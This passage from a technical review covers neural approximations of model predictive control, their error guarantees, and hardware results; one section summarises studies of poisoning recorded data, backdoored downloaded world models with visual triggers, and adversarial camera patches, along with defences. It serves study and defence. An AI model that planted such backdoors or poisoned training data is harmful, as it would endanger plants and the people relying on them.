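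Two papers from late 2026 quantify the speed gain. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) simulates a chemical reactor and a drone that moves only vertically. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard unstable test system with two states.

| | Reactor | Drone | Test system |
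|---|---|---|---|
| States | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Horizon | 10 steps | 30 steps | 5 steps |
| Training states | 6.4 million | 1.2 million | 6 million (including test data) |
| MPC, average time | 20.73 ms | 41.79 ms | 2.064 ms |
| Network, average time | 0.59 ms | 0.52 ms | 0.0278 ms |
| Speed-up | 35 times | 80 times | 74 times |

Only the drone needed the network's extra speed. It takes a new input every 50 ms, but the solver sometimes took up to 214 ms to compute one. The network never took more than 2 ms. The solver was fast enough for the reactor, which takes a new input every 30 seconds, and for the test system, which takes one every 100 ms.

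Replacing the optimiser with a network moves the optimisation offline. Solving the reactor's 6.4 million problems to generate training data takes about 37 hours on one processor core, at 20.73 ms each. If the designer changes the model, the objective function or a limit, the data no longer match the controller, so the problems must be solved again and the network retrained. An online optimiser can use the new values at the next sampling instant.

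### Training through the model

Differentiable predictive control (DPC) needs no solved examples. Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, describe the usual procedure. A network π with weights W chooses the inputs, u(k) = π(x(k)), and the model predicts where they lead from many starting states. The training loss is the average of

stage cost + penalty for broken state limits + penalty for broken input limits

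over all steps and starting states, plus a terminal penalty. The training procedure then differentiates this loss with respect to W. Part of that derivative passes through the model, because a change in W changes the input, which changes the predicted state, which changes the cost.

Suppose the network is just u = −wx and the model is again 2x + u. For a single step with the terminal cost 5x², the part of the cost that depends on w is

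(w² + 5(2 − w)²)x².

Starting from w = 0, gradient descent raises w until it reaches 5/3. If the model had the wrong sign on the input and predicted 2x − u, the bracket would be w² + 5(2 + w)², and training would make w negative. This controller would push the state of the real plant away from zero.

Approximate MPC copies whatever the optimiser does, including any exploitation of model errors. A DPC network can learn to exploit those errors directly, because its training follows gradients through the same model. But DPC avoids the millions of offline solutions, which matters most when the model is a large network. One MPC controller described below needs 2.4 seconds per solution. At that rate, a data set as large as the reactor's would take almost six months to generate on a single processor.

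DPC has had weaker guarantees than MPC. According to Wu and Drgoňa, existing guarantees that its inputs respect the limits are either probabilistic or depend on an online filter. They prove a deterministic guarantee from finitely many training samples. Training encourages the network to satisfy

h(x(k+1)) > (1 − η)h(x(k)),

where h measures the distance to a safety limit and η is between 0 and 1, so the margin can shrink only gradually. The proof assumes that a suitable input sequence exists from every safe starting state, and that the dynamics, the limits and the network are all Lipschitz. It also takes the dynamics as known, so it does not cover a learned model's errors.

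Wu and Drgoňa argue that networks trained only to imitate MPC cannot have certificates of this kind. Alsmeier and colleagues derive one for such networks, but under their own assumptions.

### A margin for the network's error

The method builds on earlier work that treats the network's error as a disturbance. Let κ(x) be the input the MPC controller would choose and κ(x) + e the input the network applies, where |e| is at most ε. The designer first chooses ε, then designs a robust MPC controller that tolerates disturbances up to ε, and then trains the network. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2020) had already combined robust MPC with a neural approximation for a robot arm.

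The MPC controller tightens its input limits by ε and its state limits by the growing effect of the error along the horizon. The error must also satisfy

L_u ε ≤ (α − α_T)/(L_F · L_x^(N−1)).

The constants have these meanings:

- L_u bounds how much the next state changes per unit of change in the input, so L_u ε is the largest disturbance the network can cause.
- L_x is the model's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. The power N−1 accounts for the disturbance's growth over the rest of the old plan.
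- L_F is the Lipschitz constant of the terminal cost F, and converts the deviation at the end of that plan into a change in F.
- α_T is the value of F at the edge of the terminal set.
- α is its value at the edge of a larger set, from which the terminal controller returns the state to the terminal set in one step.

The condition allows the shifted plan to miss the terminal set by only as much as the terminal controller can correct in the one added step. In the two-step example, let the terminal set run from −0.4 to 0.4 and ε be 0.03. The tightened input limit is 0.97, so the terminal controller u = −2x stays within it for states up to 0.485 in magnitude. The network's error moves the next state by at most 0.03 and the end of the old plan by at most 0.06. The shifted plan therefore reaches at most 0.46 in magnitude before its added step, and the terminal controller can return it to the terminal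 set.

If the condition and the other assumptions of robust MPC hold, the network inherits recursive feasibility and input-to-state stability from the MPC controller.

### Covering the states with training data

The designer still has to prove that the network's error is below ε everywhere, not just at the training states. The Lipschitz argument that bounds a model's error between data points works here too. Let L_MPC and L_NN be the Lipschitz constants of the MPC controller and the network. If the nearest training state is at a distance d and the error there is at most ε_D, the error is at most

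ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)d.

The network's error in approximating the MPC law stays below ε if every state lies within δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN) of a training state, where ε_D bounds the error at the training states and L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC law and the network. For the reactor, ε was 0.05, a tenth of the input range, ε_D was 0.01, L_MPC was 3.15 and L_NN was 3.5. The resulting δ was 0.006, so the network needed 6.4 million training states. To keep L_NN within 3.5, Alsmeier and colleagues projected the weights during training so that the product of the layers' norms stayed below that value.

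In 16,000 evaluations along 100 simulated runs, the network's largest error was 0.0009, compared with the permitted 0.05, and no run broke a limit. The margin was therefore much larger than necessary. It also includes a disturbance of up to 0.001 per step, and by the last tightened step it takes up about a quarter of the permitted range of concentrations.

The proof relies on L_MPC, which was estimated from slopes at 10,000 states and may be too low if a steeper slope was missed. The MPC controller's input can also jump, for example where the best route past an obstacle switches from one side to the other. A training state on the other side of the jump then provides no bound, however close it is. The theorem therefore requires a nearby training state within the same smooth region, which dense coverage alone does not ensure. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number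 of state variables. If the training states were spaced as closely, relative to the permitted range, as they were for the reactor, a plant with 12 state variables would need about 10²² of them.

The drone example doesn't satisfy the error condition. The drone's altitude one step ahead depends only on its present altitude and velocity, so a drone hovering at the wrong altitude cannot get closer to its target in a single step. With the published terminal cost, this keeps α to at most about 144, while α_T is 100. The right-hand side of the condition is then at most 0.05, but the permitted thrust error of 3 N gives a left-hand side of 0.15. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 100 simulated runs, although all of them stayed within the limits.

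### Checking by sampling

Yu and colleagues check the error statistically instead of covering the whole region with data. Their network outputs the inputs for all five steps, and each must be within 0.00026 of the MPC controller's, on an input range of 4. Because this bound is so strict, the constraints need almost no tightening, but meeting it required a network with eight hidden layers, most of them 256 or 512 units wide.

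The bound is so small because of their stability condition,

2ΔM + ΔN < D.

ΔM is the most that the network's errors can change the cost of a plan, and ΔN is the most that the resulting shift in the next state can change it. D is a lower bound on the stage cost outside the terminal set, about 0.078 in Yu and colleagues' example. If the condition holds, the cost still falls at every step until the state reaches the terminal set. There the controller switches to a linear feedback law, which brings the state to its target. Without the switch, the proof guarantees only that the state ends up near the target. They note that switching may cause a brief jolt.

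To check the error bound, they simulated the network from 100,000 random starting states and compared its plans with the MPC controller's at every step until the state reached the terminal set. The error stayed within the bound in 90.95% of the runs. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance of the samples, then gives 99.999% confidence that the true share is at least 90.47%. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier work used, gives a lower bound of 90.17%. With 1,000 runs, the two lower bounds would have been 84.2% and 83.6%.

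The stability guarantee may therefore fail to cover up to 9.5% of starting states. Yet in 500,000 further runs, the network always reached the target without breaking a limit. These successes alone imply, with the same confidence, that the network fails from at most about one starting state in 43,000. This calculation needs no error bound or MPC theory, but it applies only to the simulated system and starting states drawn in the same way.

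### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests can miss rare failures. A network verifier tries to prove a statement for every state in a region, or finds a state where it is false. It can use the binary encoding of ReLU units described earlier, for example, or calculate bounds on the output of each layer.

The statement need not mention the MPC controller. For the plant 2x + u with inputs between −1 and 1, the largest invariant set runs from −1 to 1. A network is safe if its input always keeps the next state in this set:

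−1 − 2x ≤ π(x) ≤ 1 − 2x.

At x = 0.3, any permitted input up to 0.4 is safe, but at x = 0.95, only inputs from −1 to −0.9 are. If an MPC controller chooses −1 at x = 0.95 and the network outputs −0.88 instead, the state moves to 1.02, from which no permitted input can bring it back. The same error of 0.12 would be harmless at x = 0.3, and an average over ordinary runs barely shows the difference.

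A lane-keeping case study applied such a check to three neural controllers and found counterexamples for all three within minutes, even though their nominal performance matched that of MPC. The check also accounted for the car's ability to sense the road ahead, which reduced false alarms. A worst-case analysis without this preview assumes that each bend comes without warning, so it can reject states from which a controller with preview would be safe. In a simulated example in *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021), a car with five steps of preview stayed in its lane, while one whose safety supervisor had no preview left the lane at the second step from the same starting state.

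MPC controllers can fail such checks too. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* tested an MPC cruise controller that ignored disturbances and assumed that the vehicle ahead would keep its speed. Verification succeeded for one vehicle configuration after 7.0 minutes, but the search found a counterexample for another after 5.2 minutes.

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the designer can solve the MPC problem at that state, add the solution to the training data and retrain the network. Even if the verifier finds no counterexample, the proof still depends on the plant model used for the check. *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (2025) accounts for part of the uncertainty in that model by calculating sets that the plant cannot leave under the neural controller despite bounded disturbances. It also examines when the result extends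 to a nonlinear plant.

### Two errors in one margin

If the model is itself learned, its one-step error uses up part of the same margin as the controller network's error. With w as the largest total disturbance that the MPC design tolerates and η as the bound on the model's error, the requirement is

η + L_u ε ≤ w.

In the reactor example, the data requirement rises quickly with model error. The design tolerates a total of 0.0035, of which 0.0025 is for the network and 0.001 for other disturbances. If a learned model had an error of 0.002 and the total stayed the same, ε would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.03. The training states would then have to be twice as close together, which in four dimensions takes 16 times as many states, or about 100 million. With a model error of 0.003, ε would have to be 0.01. The design already allows that much error at the training states, so no amount of data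 would be enough unless the network fitted those states better.

Alsmeier and colleagues include model error among the disturbances their theorem covers, but they assume these disturbances are random and independent from step to step. A learned model's errors are not independent, so they violate this assumption.

### A building with learned model and learned controller

Xu and colleagues tested this combination on a simulated apartment building in Spain with four flats and eight heating zones. The controller sets four thermostats every 15 minutes to minimise the electricity bill under a tariff with three price levels while keeping every zone between 19 and 24 °C. A transformer predicts the temperatures and the electricity use, and a small network trained by DPC chooses the settings. In a second version, which they call end-to-end, they train the predictor and the controller together, so the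 predictor also learns from the control objective.

Joint training creates a new way to exploit the model, because the loss includes the predicted bill and the predictor could lower the loss by predicting negative electricity use. Xu and colleagues prevent this by counting negative predictions as zero.

The table shows the results for the coldest week of the year, with a one-hour horizon. Violations are in degree-hours, so one zone that is 1 °C too cold for an hour counts as one.

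| Controller | Bill | Violations | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online MPC | €223 | 15.3 | 2.4 s |
| Online MPC, tightened | €229 | 0.09 | 12.1 s |
| DPC | €197 | 55.4 | 0.4 ms |
| DPC, tightened | €247 | 0 | 0.4 ms |
| End-to-end DPC | €200 | 277.1 | 0.4 ms |
| End-to-end DPC, tightened | €249 | 0 | 0.4 ms |

Without tightening, the two networks gave the lowest bills but broke the temperature limits far more than online MPC. The team chose the settings to provoke violations, so the results don't show how the methods would rank in normal use. With tightening, the networks' bills were about 8% higher than tightened MPC's. The networks' speed had no practical benefit here, since even 12 seconds is short compared with 15 minutes.

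The margins come from conformal prediction, with a 1% miss rate at each step. For the end-to-end version in the table, the margin grows from 1.2 °C at the first step to 2.35 °C at the fourth. Taking 2.35 °C off both ends of the permitted 5 °C range leaves only 0.3 °C. With a two-hour horizon, only 4 of 80 end-to-end training configurations had margins that left a usable range at every step.

To certify a controller, Xu and colleagues combine the two sources of error in a single probability. They measure the share of separate test scenarios in which the first input is permitted and the predicted temperatures satisfy the tightened limits. They use Hoeffding's inequality to turn this share into a lower bound on the probability that both conditions hold. They then subtract the 1% miss rate for the model's error to get a lower bound on the probability that the real temperatures stay within their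 limits.

With a one-hour horizon, the median bound was 0.814 for end-to-end DPC and zero for ordinary DPC. A major reason is that joint training reduced the first margin by 31% on average. However, the bound covers only one of the week's 672 15-minute steps. It can also be far too pessimistic, since no ordinary DPC configuration had a bound above 0.003, yet the tightened ordinary DPC controller broke no limit all week. The model's errors were also measured under recorded thermostat settings, so the 1% miss rate may not hold when the new controller applies different ones.

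## What can an attacker do to a learned model?

The model errors described so far arise by accident. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, in three places:

- The recordings. An attacker who changes the data used to identify the model changes what the model learns. Researchers call this data poisoning.
- The trained model. A pretrained network from someone else may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular signal, the trigger.
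- The live measurements. False sensor readings make the controller plan from a state that the plant is not in, even if the model is intact.

### Why a planner is exposed

A fixed feedback law such as u = −1.5x does not use a model while it runs, so an attacker has to change the law or its measurements. With MPC, an attacker only has to change the predictions, because the optimiser then computes the harmful input from them. The optimiser also calculates the cost with the false model, so the reported cost can look normal.

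Poisoned recordings could make the earlier plant 2x + u, with inputs between −1 and 1, look like x(k+1) = u, as if the state vanished on its own. At x = 0.8, the two-step controller from the first worked example would then apply no input and compute a cost of 0.64, whereas with the correct model it would compute 3.2. The real state would move to 1.6. The gap between this measurement and the predicted 0 would reveal the fault, but by then no permitted input could bring the state back.

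Accuracy tests can miss a manipulated model. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small change to the weights of a network that models a pole on a cart. The change significantly altered the planner's behaviour but hardly affected the model's likelihood score, a standard measure of prediction quality.

### Poisoned recordings

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) analyzed data poisoning against controllers designed directly from data, and believed they were the first to do so. In their simulations, small, well-chosen changes to a dataset could make the closed loop unstable. Recordings with more varied inputs, which normally help identification, sometimes made the attack more effective.

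The example above is the simplest case of a theorem that Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*. A feedback law u = cx stabilises the false plant x(k+1) = u only if c lies between −1 and 1. On the real plant, the same law multiplies the state at every step by 2 + c, which is more than 1, so every design that works on the false data fails on the plant. In general, this happens when the false data shift all the plant's eigenvalues by at least 2. With a smaller shift, some designs stabilise both the false plant and the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant or the design method, but must be able to rewrite the recorded states.

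In a simulated chemical reactor with four states, the design software reported a stable loop while the true state diverged. Digge and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because the false data form a consistent trajectory. But that trajectory soon moved far from the true one, so an engineer who knows the reactor's normal operating range might notice the attack.

A cleverer attack may be undetectable. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that no test can reliably detect poisoning from the dataset alone. Suppose a file contains a cart's recorded speeds. The sensor may measure speed, or it may measure speed plus position and an attacker may have subtracted the position. Both cases produce the same file. Extra sensors do not resolve this, because the designer does not know how their readings should be related. The paper also shows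 that if an attacker can change the unprotected data at will, those data cannot improve any worst-case guarantee, and no dataset can certify a hard limit on a quantity whose recordings are unprotected.

The test used a simulated pendulum on a cart and predictive control that works directly with recorded trajectories. Only the stored cart speeds were false, yet the standard controller diverged in all 20 trials. A controller that ignored the speed data followed its target but broke the speed limit. The proposed method also starts by ignoring the speed data, then learns from live measurements how speed depends on the protected readings and reconstructs the true recording. It broke the speed limit slightly at the start and respected all limits afterwards. The method assumes unaltered live measurements and a linear plant without noise.

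These three studies concern linear plants. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked neural networks, mainly the latent world model TD-MPC2. After the network had learned from a million clean samples, its owner updated it with 5,000 new ones, and the attacker could change the recorded next state in at most 10% of these. The attack lowered the average score on each of 12 simulated tasks by between 4% and 25%. The largest drop, from 637 to 478, was on a task in which a dog runs. Random perturbations did less damage on ten of the tasks, but slightly more on a cube-stacking task and more than twice as much on a pushing task.

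The usual defences against poisoned data mostly failed. On the pushing task, a detector that flags samples that disagree with a trusted model caught 40% of the poisoned sequences in a crude version of the attack. It caught only 8% in the stealthy version used for the main results, where it ranked poisoned and clean sequences no better than chance. Discarding the most suspicious samples during training made the damage worse on a walking task, perhaps because it removed clean samples. The attack weakened when the owner added more clean data. In the main tests, the attacker knows the network's exact weights, which is realistic mainly for openly published models.

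### A backdoor in a supplied world model

As world models become more expensive to train, more designers will download one instead. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if the supplier is malicious. The attacker controls only the released network, while the victim chooses the task, the controller and the data, none of which has been tampered with.

An attacker can train the model so that a trigger in the camera image changes its predictions, making the attacker's chosen action look best. The victim's optimiser then selects that action. The model contains no explicit rule linking the trigger to the action, and the victim never sees the trigger before deployment.

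In four of the eight tasks, a CEM planner used LeWorldModel to search for actions. In the other four, the victim trained a policy network inside the world model DreamerV3, much as differentiable predictive control trains a controller through a model. The table gives success rates in per cent for the planner and scores for the policy. An alignment of 1 means the actions point exactly in the attacker's chosen direction, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

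| Task | Clean model | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (planner) | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom (planner) | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
| Push-T (planner) | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Cube (planner) | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Walker, walking (policy) | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Cheetah, running (policy) | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quadruped, walking (policy) | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
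| Walker, running (policy) | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |

The trigger alone does not explain the failures, because the same image change had little effect with a clean model. The walking score stayed at 940, and the cheetah's score fell only from 887 to 875. The attack's effect ended when the trigger disappeared. On Reacher, the planner's alignment was 0.02 before the trigger appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards, and the arm then completed its task.

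In the last row, the attacker prepared the model for walking, but the victim trained the policy to run. Two of the six joints moved opposite to the attacker's choice, which explains the low alignment, but the score still collapsed. So an attacker who only wants to cause a failure does not need to know the victim's task.

A victim could sometimes notice the backdoor without seeing the trigger. The quadruped lost a quarter of its normal score, though a victim would need a clean model for comparison to notice the drop. Riaño and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of four backdoored models with those of seven clean ones. One backdoored model was clearly abnormal, but the other three were within the normal range on every measure.

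Repairing the model did not work well either. On Reacher, retraining on clean data cut the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's choice from 95% to 39%, but the success rate with the trigger stayed at 8%. Removing suspicious units, with or without retraining, left a similar failure unless the team removed so many that normal performance collapsed too. On the walking task, ordinary retraining had no effect on the attack. Much more aggressive retraining removed it but lowered the normal score to about 670.

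Detecting the trigger was easier when the attack was not designed to evade detection. One detector blends each camera image with several clean ones and checks whether the network's description of the scene changes unusually little. It separated triggered from normal images perfectly for two types of trigger. Against an attack adapted to this detector, it did no better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded in 96% of triggered episodes. Even a perfect detector would need a safe fallback, because the controller still has to apply some input after an alarm.

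### False readings while the controller runs

An attacker can also change the model's input without altering the model. In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) placed a small computed patch in the camera image given to an unmodified world model. The patch lowers the predicted value of the plans the model would otherwise rate highest, so that worse plans rank above them. The attack almost stopped working when the team removed this part and kept the rest. A planner chooses by the order of its best candidates, so a patch can change its decision even if the one-step prediction errors stay small.

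The patch reduced TD-MPC2's average score by 92% to 99.8% on three simulated tasks, while a random patch reduced it by 2% to 51%. DreamerV3 was less sensitive on four control tasks, where its score fell by 10% to 70%. On four Atari games its score fell by over 90%, but random patches did almost as much damage, so those results are weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness. Standard image filters weakened the attack but did not stop it. Like the poisoning of TD-MPC2, the attack assumes full access to the network.

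Predictive controllers without neural networks are also vulnerable. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) computed small false readings that caused tracking errors about ten times as large as random disturbances did in simulations of oscillating masses and a quadrotor. They point out that live readings are usually checked less than stored data, and that encryption does not help if the attacker changes a sensor's physical surroundings. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) reports successful attacks through the commands and observations given to an ordinary MPC controller for a simulated four-legged robot.

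An attacker can also forge the forecasts that a controller relies on. In *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022) did this to a battery controller's demand forecasts and raised its control cost by 8,500%. They used real electricity demand data, but this attack and all the others described here were simulated. Riaño and colleagues did not test whether a printed trigger works through a real camera, where lighting and viewing angle vary. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms have these weaknesses, but not how often an attacker could exploit them on a real plant.

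### Which protections apply

Control over the data sources has the strongest theoretical support, because Shinohara and colleagues prove that only protected data can support worst-case guarantees. They recommend protected storage for every output that has a hard safety limit. For a downloaded model, the designer needs to know who trained it and whether anyone has changed it since. Training the model in-house avoids a supplier's backdoor, but the recordings used for training can still be poisoned.

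Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal a poisoned model once it is running. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models' average prediction error during operation was higher than the clean model's on all 12 tasks, by 9% on one and more than threefold on another, so a monitor would have had something to detect. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor until its trigger appears. Riaño and colleagues consider the comparison promising but did not test it, and they note that it comes after the first affected action.

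Comparing predictions with sensor readings also requires trustworthy sensors, because an attacker who controls the readings can choose values that agree with the predictions. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025), on chemical plants, notes that neural attack detectors need many labelled examples and may not recognise new kinds of attack. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, instead infer which sensors are compromised, choose control inputs that make the competing explanations easier to distinguish, and switch off the suspected sensors. On an inverted pendulum, this worked significantly better than methods that only discount outliers or rely on predictions.

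A safety filter helps if its model does not come from the same data or supplier as the planner's. The braking filter described earlier, which assumes that the car can slow down at 4 m/s², would still work if an attacker poisoned the planner's network. It would fail if the attacker falsified the measured distance to the wall, so it also needs its own sensors. None of the poisoning and backdoor studies described here tested such a filter. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest evidence. It uses a shield to protect learned controllers against manipulated states, and reports that the shield was effective in simulations of an F-16 aircraft and humanoid robots.

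### Why error bounds do not cover an attack

A backdoored model can have normal errors on every clean image, so conformal prediction calibrated on clean data gives it a normal error bound, but that bound isn't guaranteed to hold for images with the trigger. Limiting the miss rate to 10% offers no protection either, because the attacker decides when the misses occur.

Poisoned recordings can corrupt the calibration. In the example, the false model x(k+1) = u fits the false recordings perfectly. If the designer calibrates on other recordings from the same source, every measured error is zero, so the error bound is also zero. The model's real one-step error is 2|x|, which is 1.6 at x = 0.8.

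The long-run coverage of online conformal prediction holds even against an attacker, provided the attacker has not tampered with the measurements. But the bound grows only after a prediction error exceeds it, and in the example a single wrong action was enough to lose control of the plant.

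## What has been shown on real machines?

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulation. A hardware test is harder because the controller has to use the network's predictions to choose inputs for a machine with friction, delays and sensor faults that nobody programmed into a simulation. Many studies use real data but don't test the controller on a real machine. In *Model Predictive Control of Diesel Engine Emissions Based on Neural Network Modeling* (2023), a feedforward network learned an engine's emissions from real measurements, but the controller, which planned with a separate recurrent network, ran only on a simulated engine.

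Process plants have used neural predictors since the 1990s. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* reports wide industrial adoption but gives no figures from plants. This adoption suggests operators found the predictors useful, but it doesn't show how much the predictors improved on linear models.

### Buildings

A building changes temperature slowly, so a controller has minutes to compute each plan. Bünning, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*, used MPC to heat and cool an occupied apartment in Switzerland. They compared three models learned from its recorded data:

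- a neural network whose prediction is a convex function of the planned inputs
- a random forest, which combines many decision trees
- a linear formula whose structure reflects the physics of heat flow.

MPC used 26% to 49% less energy than the apartment's existing controller, which switches heating and cooling on and off at fixed temperatures. Comfort was satisfactory with all three models. The linear formula needed less data and computation than the two more flexible models, and its predictions were significantly more accurate even when training data were abundant. The flexible models had not learned any nonlinear effects, such as those of sunlight or occupants, that would have justified their complexity.

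Savings in part of a building can be misleading. Bünning and colleagues cite an earlier controller with a neural network that saved up to 50% in a set of university rooms. But if a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculate the resulting error. If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the overestimate divided by the true saving is

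α_in / α_out,

where α_in is the heat flow per degree between the room and its neighbours, and α_out is the heat flow per degree between the room and the outdoors. In their simulated example the ratio is 2. The controlled room's heating bill fell by $1.83 over five days, but the whole building's fell by only $0.62. For a room with no outside walls, the entire saving is fictitious.

Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 reported tests that controlled only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly corrected for heat flow between the controlled and uncontrolled parts. The Swiss apartment is also one unit of a larger building, so heat exchange with neighbouring units may account for part of its savings.

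Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the heat pump of a whole occupied house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025). They ran MPC for one month and a reinforcement learning controller for another. Both controllers planned with physics-based models fitted to data, not deep networks. MPC used 18.1% less energy than a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%), and reinforcement learning used 20.9% less (2.6% to 38.3%). These intervals are too wide to show which controller saved more.

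Reinforcement learning kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The team estimates that installing reinforcement learning in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for MPC.

### A hexapod that learned from 17 minutes of data

Legged robots are difficult to model from physics because their feet slip and strike the ground. In *Learning Image-Conditioned Dynamics Models for Control of Under-actuated Legged Millirobots*, Nagabandi, Yang and colleagues (2017) used a 10 cm robot that weighs about 30 grams and has six legs driven by two motors. On each surface, they applied random leg speeds and recorded 200 five-second runs, or 17 minutes of data. They trained a feedforward network to predict the change in the robot's state over 0.1 seconds. At each step, the controller used the network to predict the results of 500 random four-action sequences,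 then applied the first action of the best one. It therefore planned only 0.4 seconds ahead.

The baseline was differential drive, which steers by running the legs on the two sides at different speeds. The two methods did about equally well at low speeds, but the network-based controller followed paths more accurately at high speeds, where the legs lose traction. The table shows the average cost of following a straight line over ten runs (lower is better).

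| Controller | On carpet | On styrofoam |
|---|---|---|
| Differential drive | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| Network trained on carpet | 5.7 | 18.6 |
| Network trained on styrofoam | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Network trained on both | 7.5 | 15.8 |

On hardware, a network trained on the wrong surface did worse than differential drive, which uses no learned model. This is a clear example of failure outside the training data. Training on both carpet and styrofoam did not solve the problem, because the same action has different effects on each and the network's inputs did not identify the surface.

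The team then gave the network an image from a small camera on the robot, processed by a pretrained image network. One model trained this way did about as well on four surfaces as a separate model for each. Its training data included all four surfaces, so the test does not show how well it would do on a new one.

More data also helped, reducing the cost of a right turn on carpet from 29.4 with four minutes of data to 11.5 with about half an hour. The set-up used external motion-capture cameras to locate the robot and a laptop to compute the plans. Nagabandi and colleagues note that the model's predictions diverge after a few steps, and that a fixed model cannot account for the deterioration of the robot's legs and motors over time.

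### Robot arms that plan with latent world models

*V-JEPA 2* compares its planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, with Octo, a policy network that maps images directly to actions. Octo was trained on over a million recorded trajectories and then on DROID, the arm recordings from which V-JEPA 2-AC learned. The table shows average success rates in two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
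|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, although it planned only one step ahead. A pick-and-place task of 18 actions took almost five minutes of planning. Cosmos, which predicts video images instead of latent states, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples and failed every pick-and-place trial.

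The V-JEPA 2-AC team also had to find a suitable camera position by trial and error. When the robot's base is out of view, the image does not show which way an action will move the arm.

The pick-and-place results depended on intermediate goal images that the user supplied. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner with the same architecture received only the final image and failed all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. To pick up an object, the arm first has to move in a way that makes the scene look less like the goal, and the planner avoids such moves.

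The remedy was a second world model that predicts several steps at once. A high-level planner uses it to find a route to the goal, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the target for the ordinary planner. Both models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings. Success rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, and from 30% to 70% on opening and closing drawers. The remaining failures came mainly from near misses and errors in judging depth. The 50 trials per object were ten set-ups run five times each, with very consistent results, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent trials.

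The difficulty remained with a much larger model. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on 6,692 hours of robot actions, about 100 times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC had. It compared them on a real arm with π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, policies that take a written instruction and output actions directly.

| Controller | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
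|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |

RoboJEPA was better than the policies at grasping and lifting but worse at pick and place. Zholus and colleagues suggest that the policies did badly at lifting because DROID contains few instructions with verbs such as "lift". RoboJEPA received an image of the goal instead of words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. Success generally rose with model size, and models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Zholus and colleagues expect a larger and more varied set of recordings to help more than larger models would.

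### A planner that takes over when a policy fails

"Back on Track" (Crosby and colleagues, October 2026) uses the world model only when an existing policy is struggling. Five small networks estimate from the current state how close the policy is to finishing the task. If their average estimate shows too little progress, a CEM planner uses the world model to find a short correction, then returns control to the policy. On a real arm, the policy had 30 seconds to open a lunchbox by gripping its cloth lid. It had learned from 105 demonstrations that all began in the same pose, but the tests rotated the arm's starting configuration by up to 9°.

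The search stays near collected actions in two ways. It starts from the action sequence that the policy itself proposes, and it varies that sequence only in patterns found in the recordings. The planner treats each recorded sequence as one long vector and calculates the covariance of these vectors. A candidate then differs from the policy's proposal by

δ = s V Λ^½ ε.

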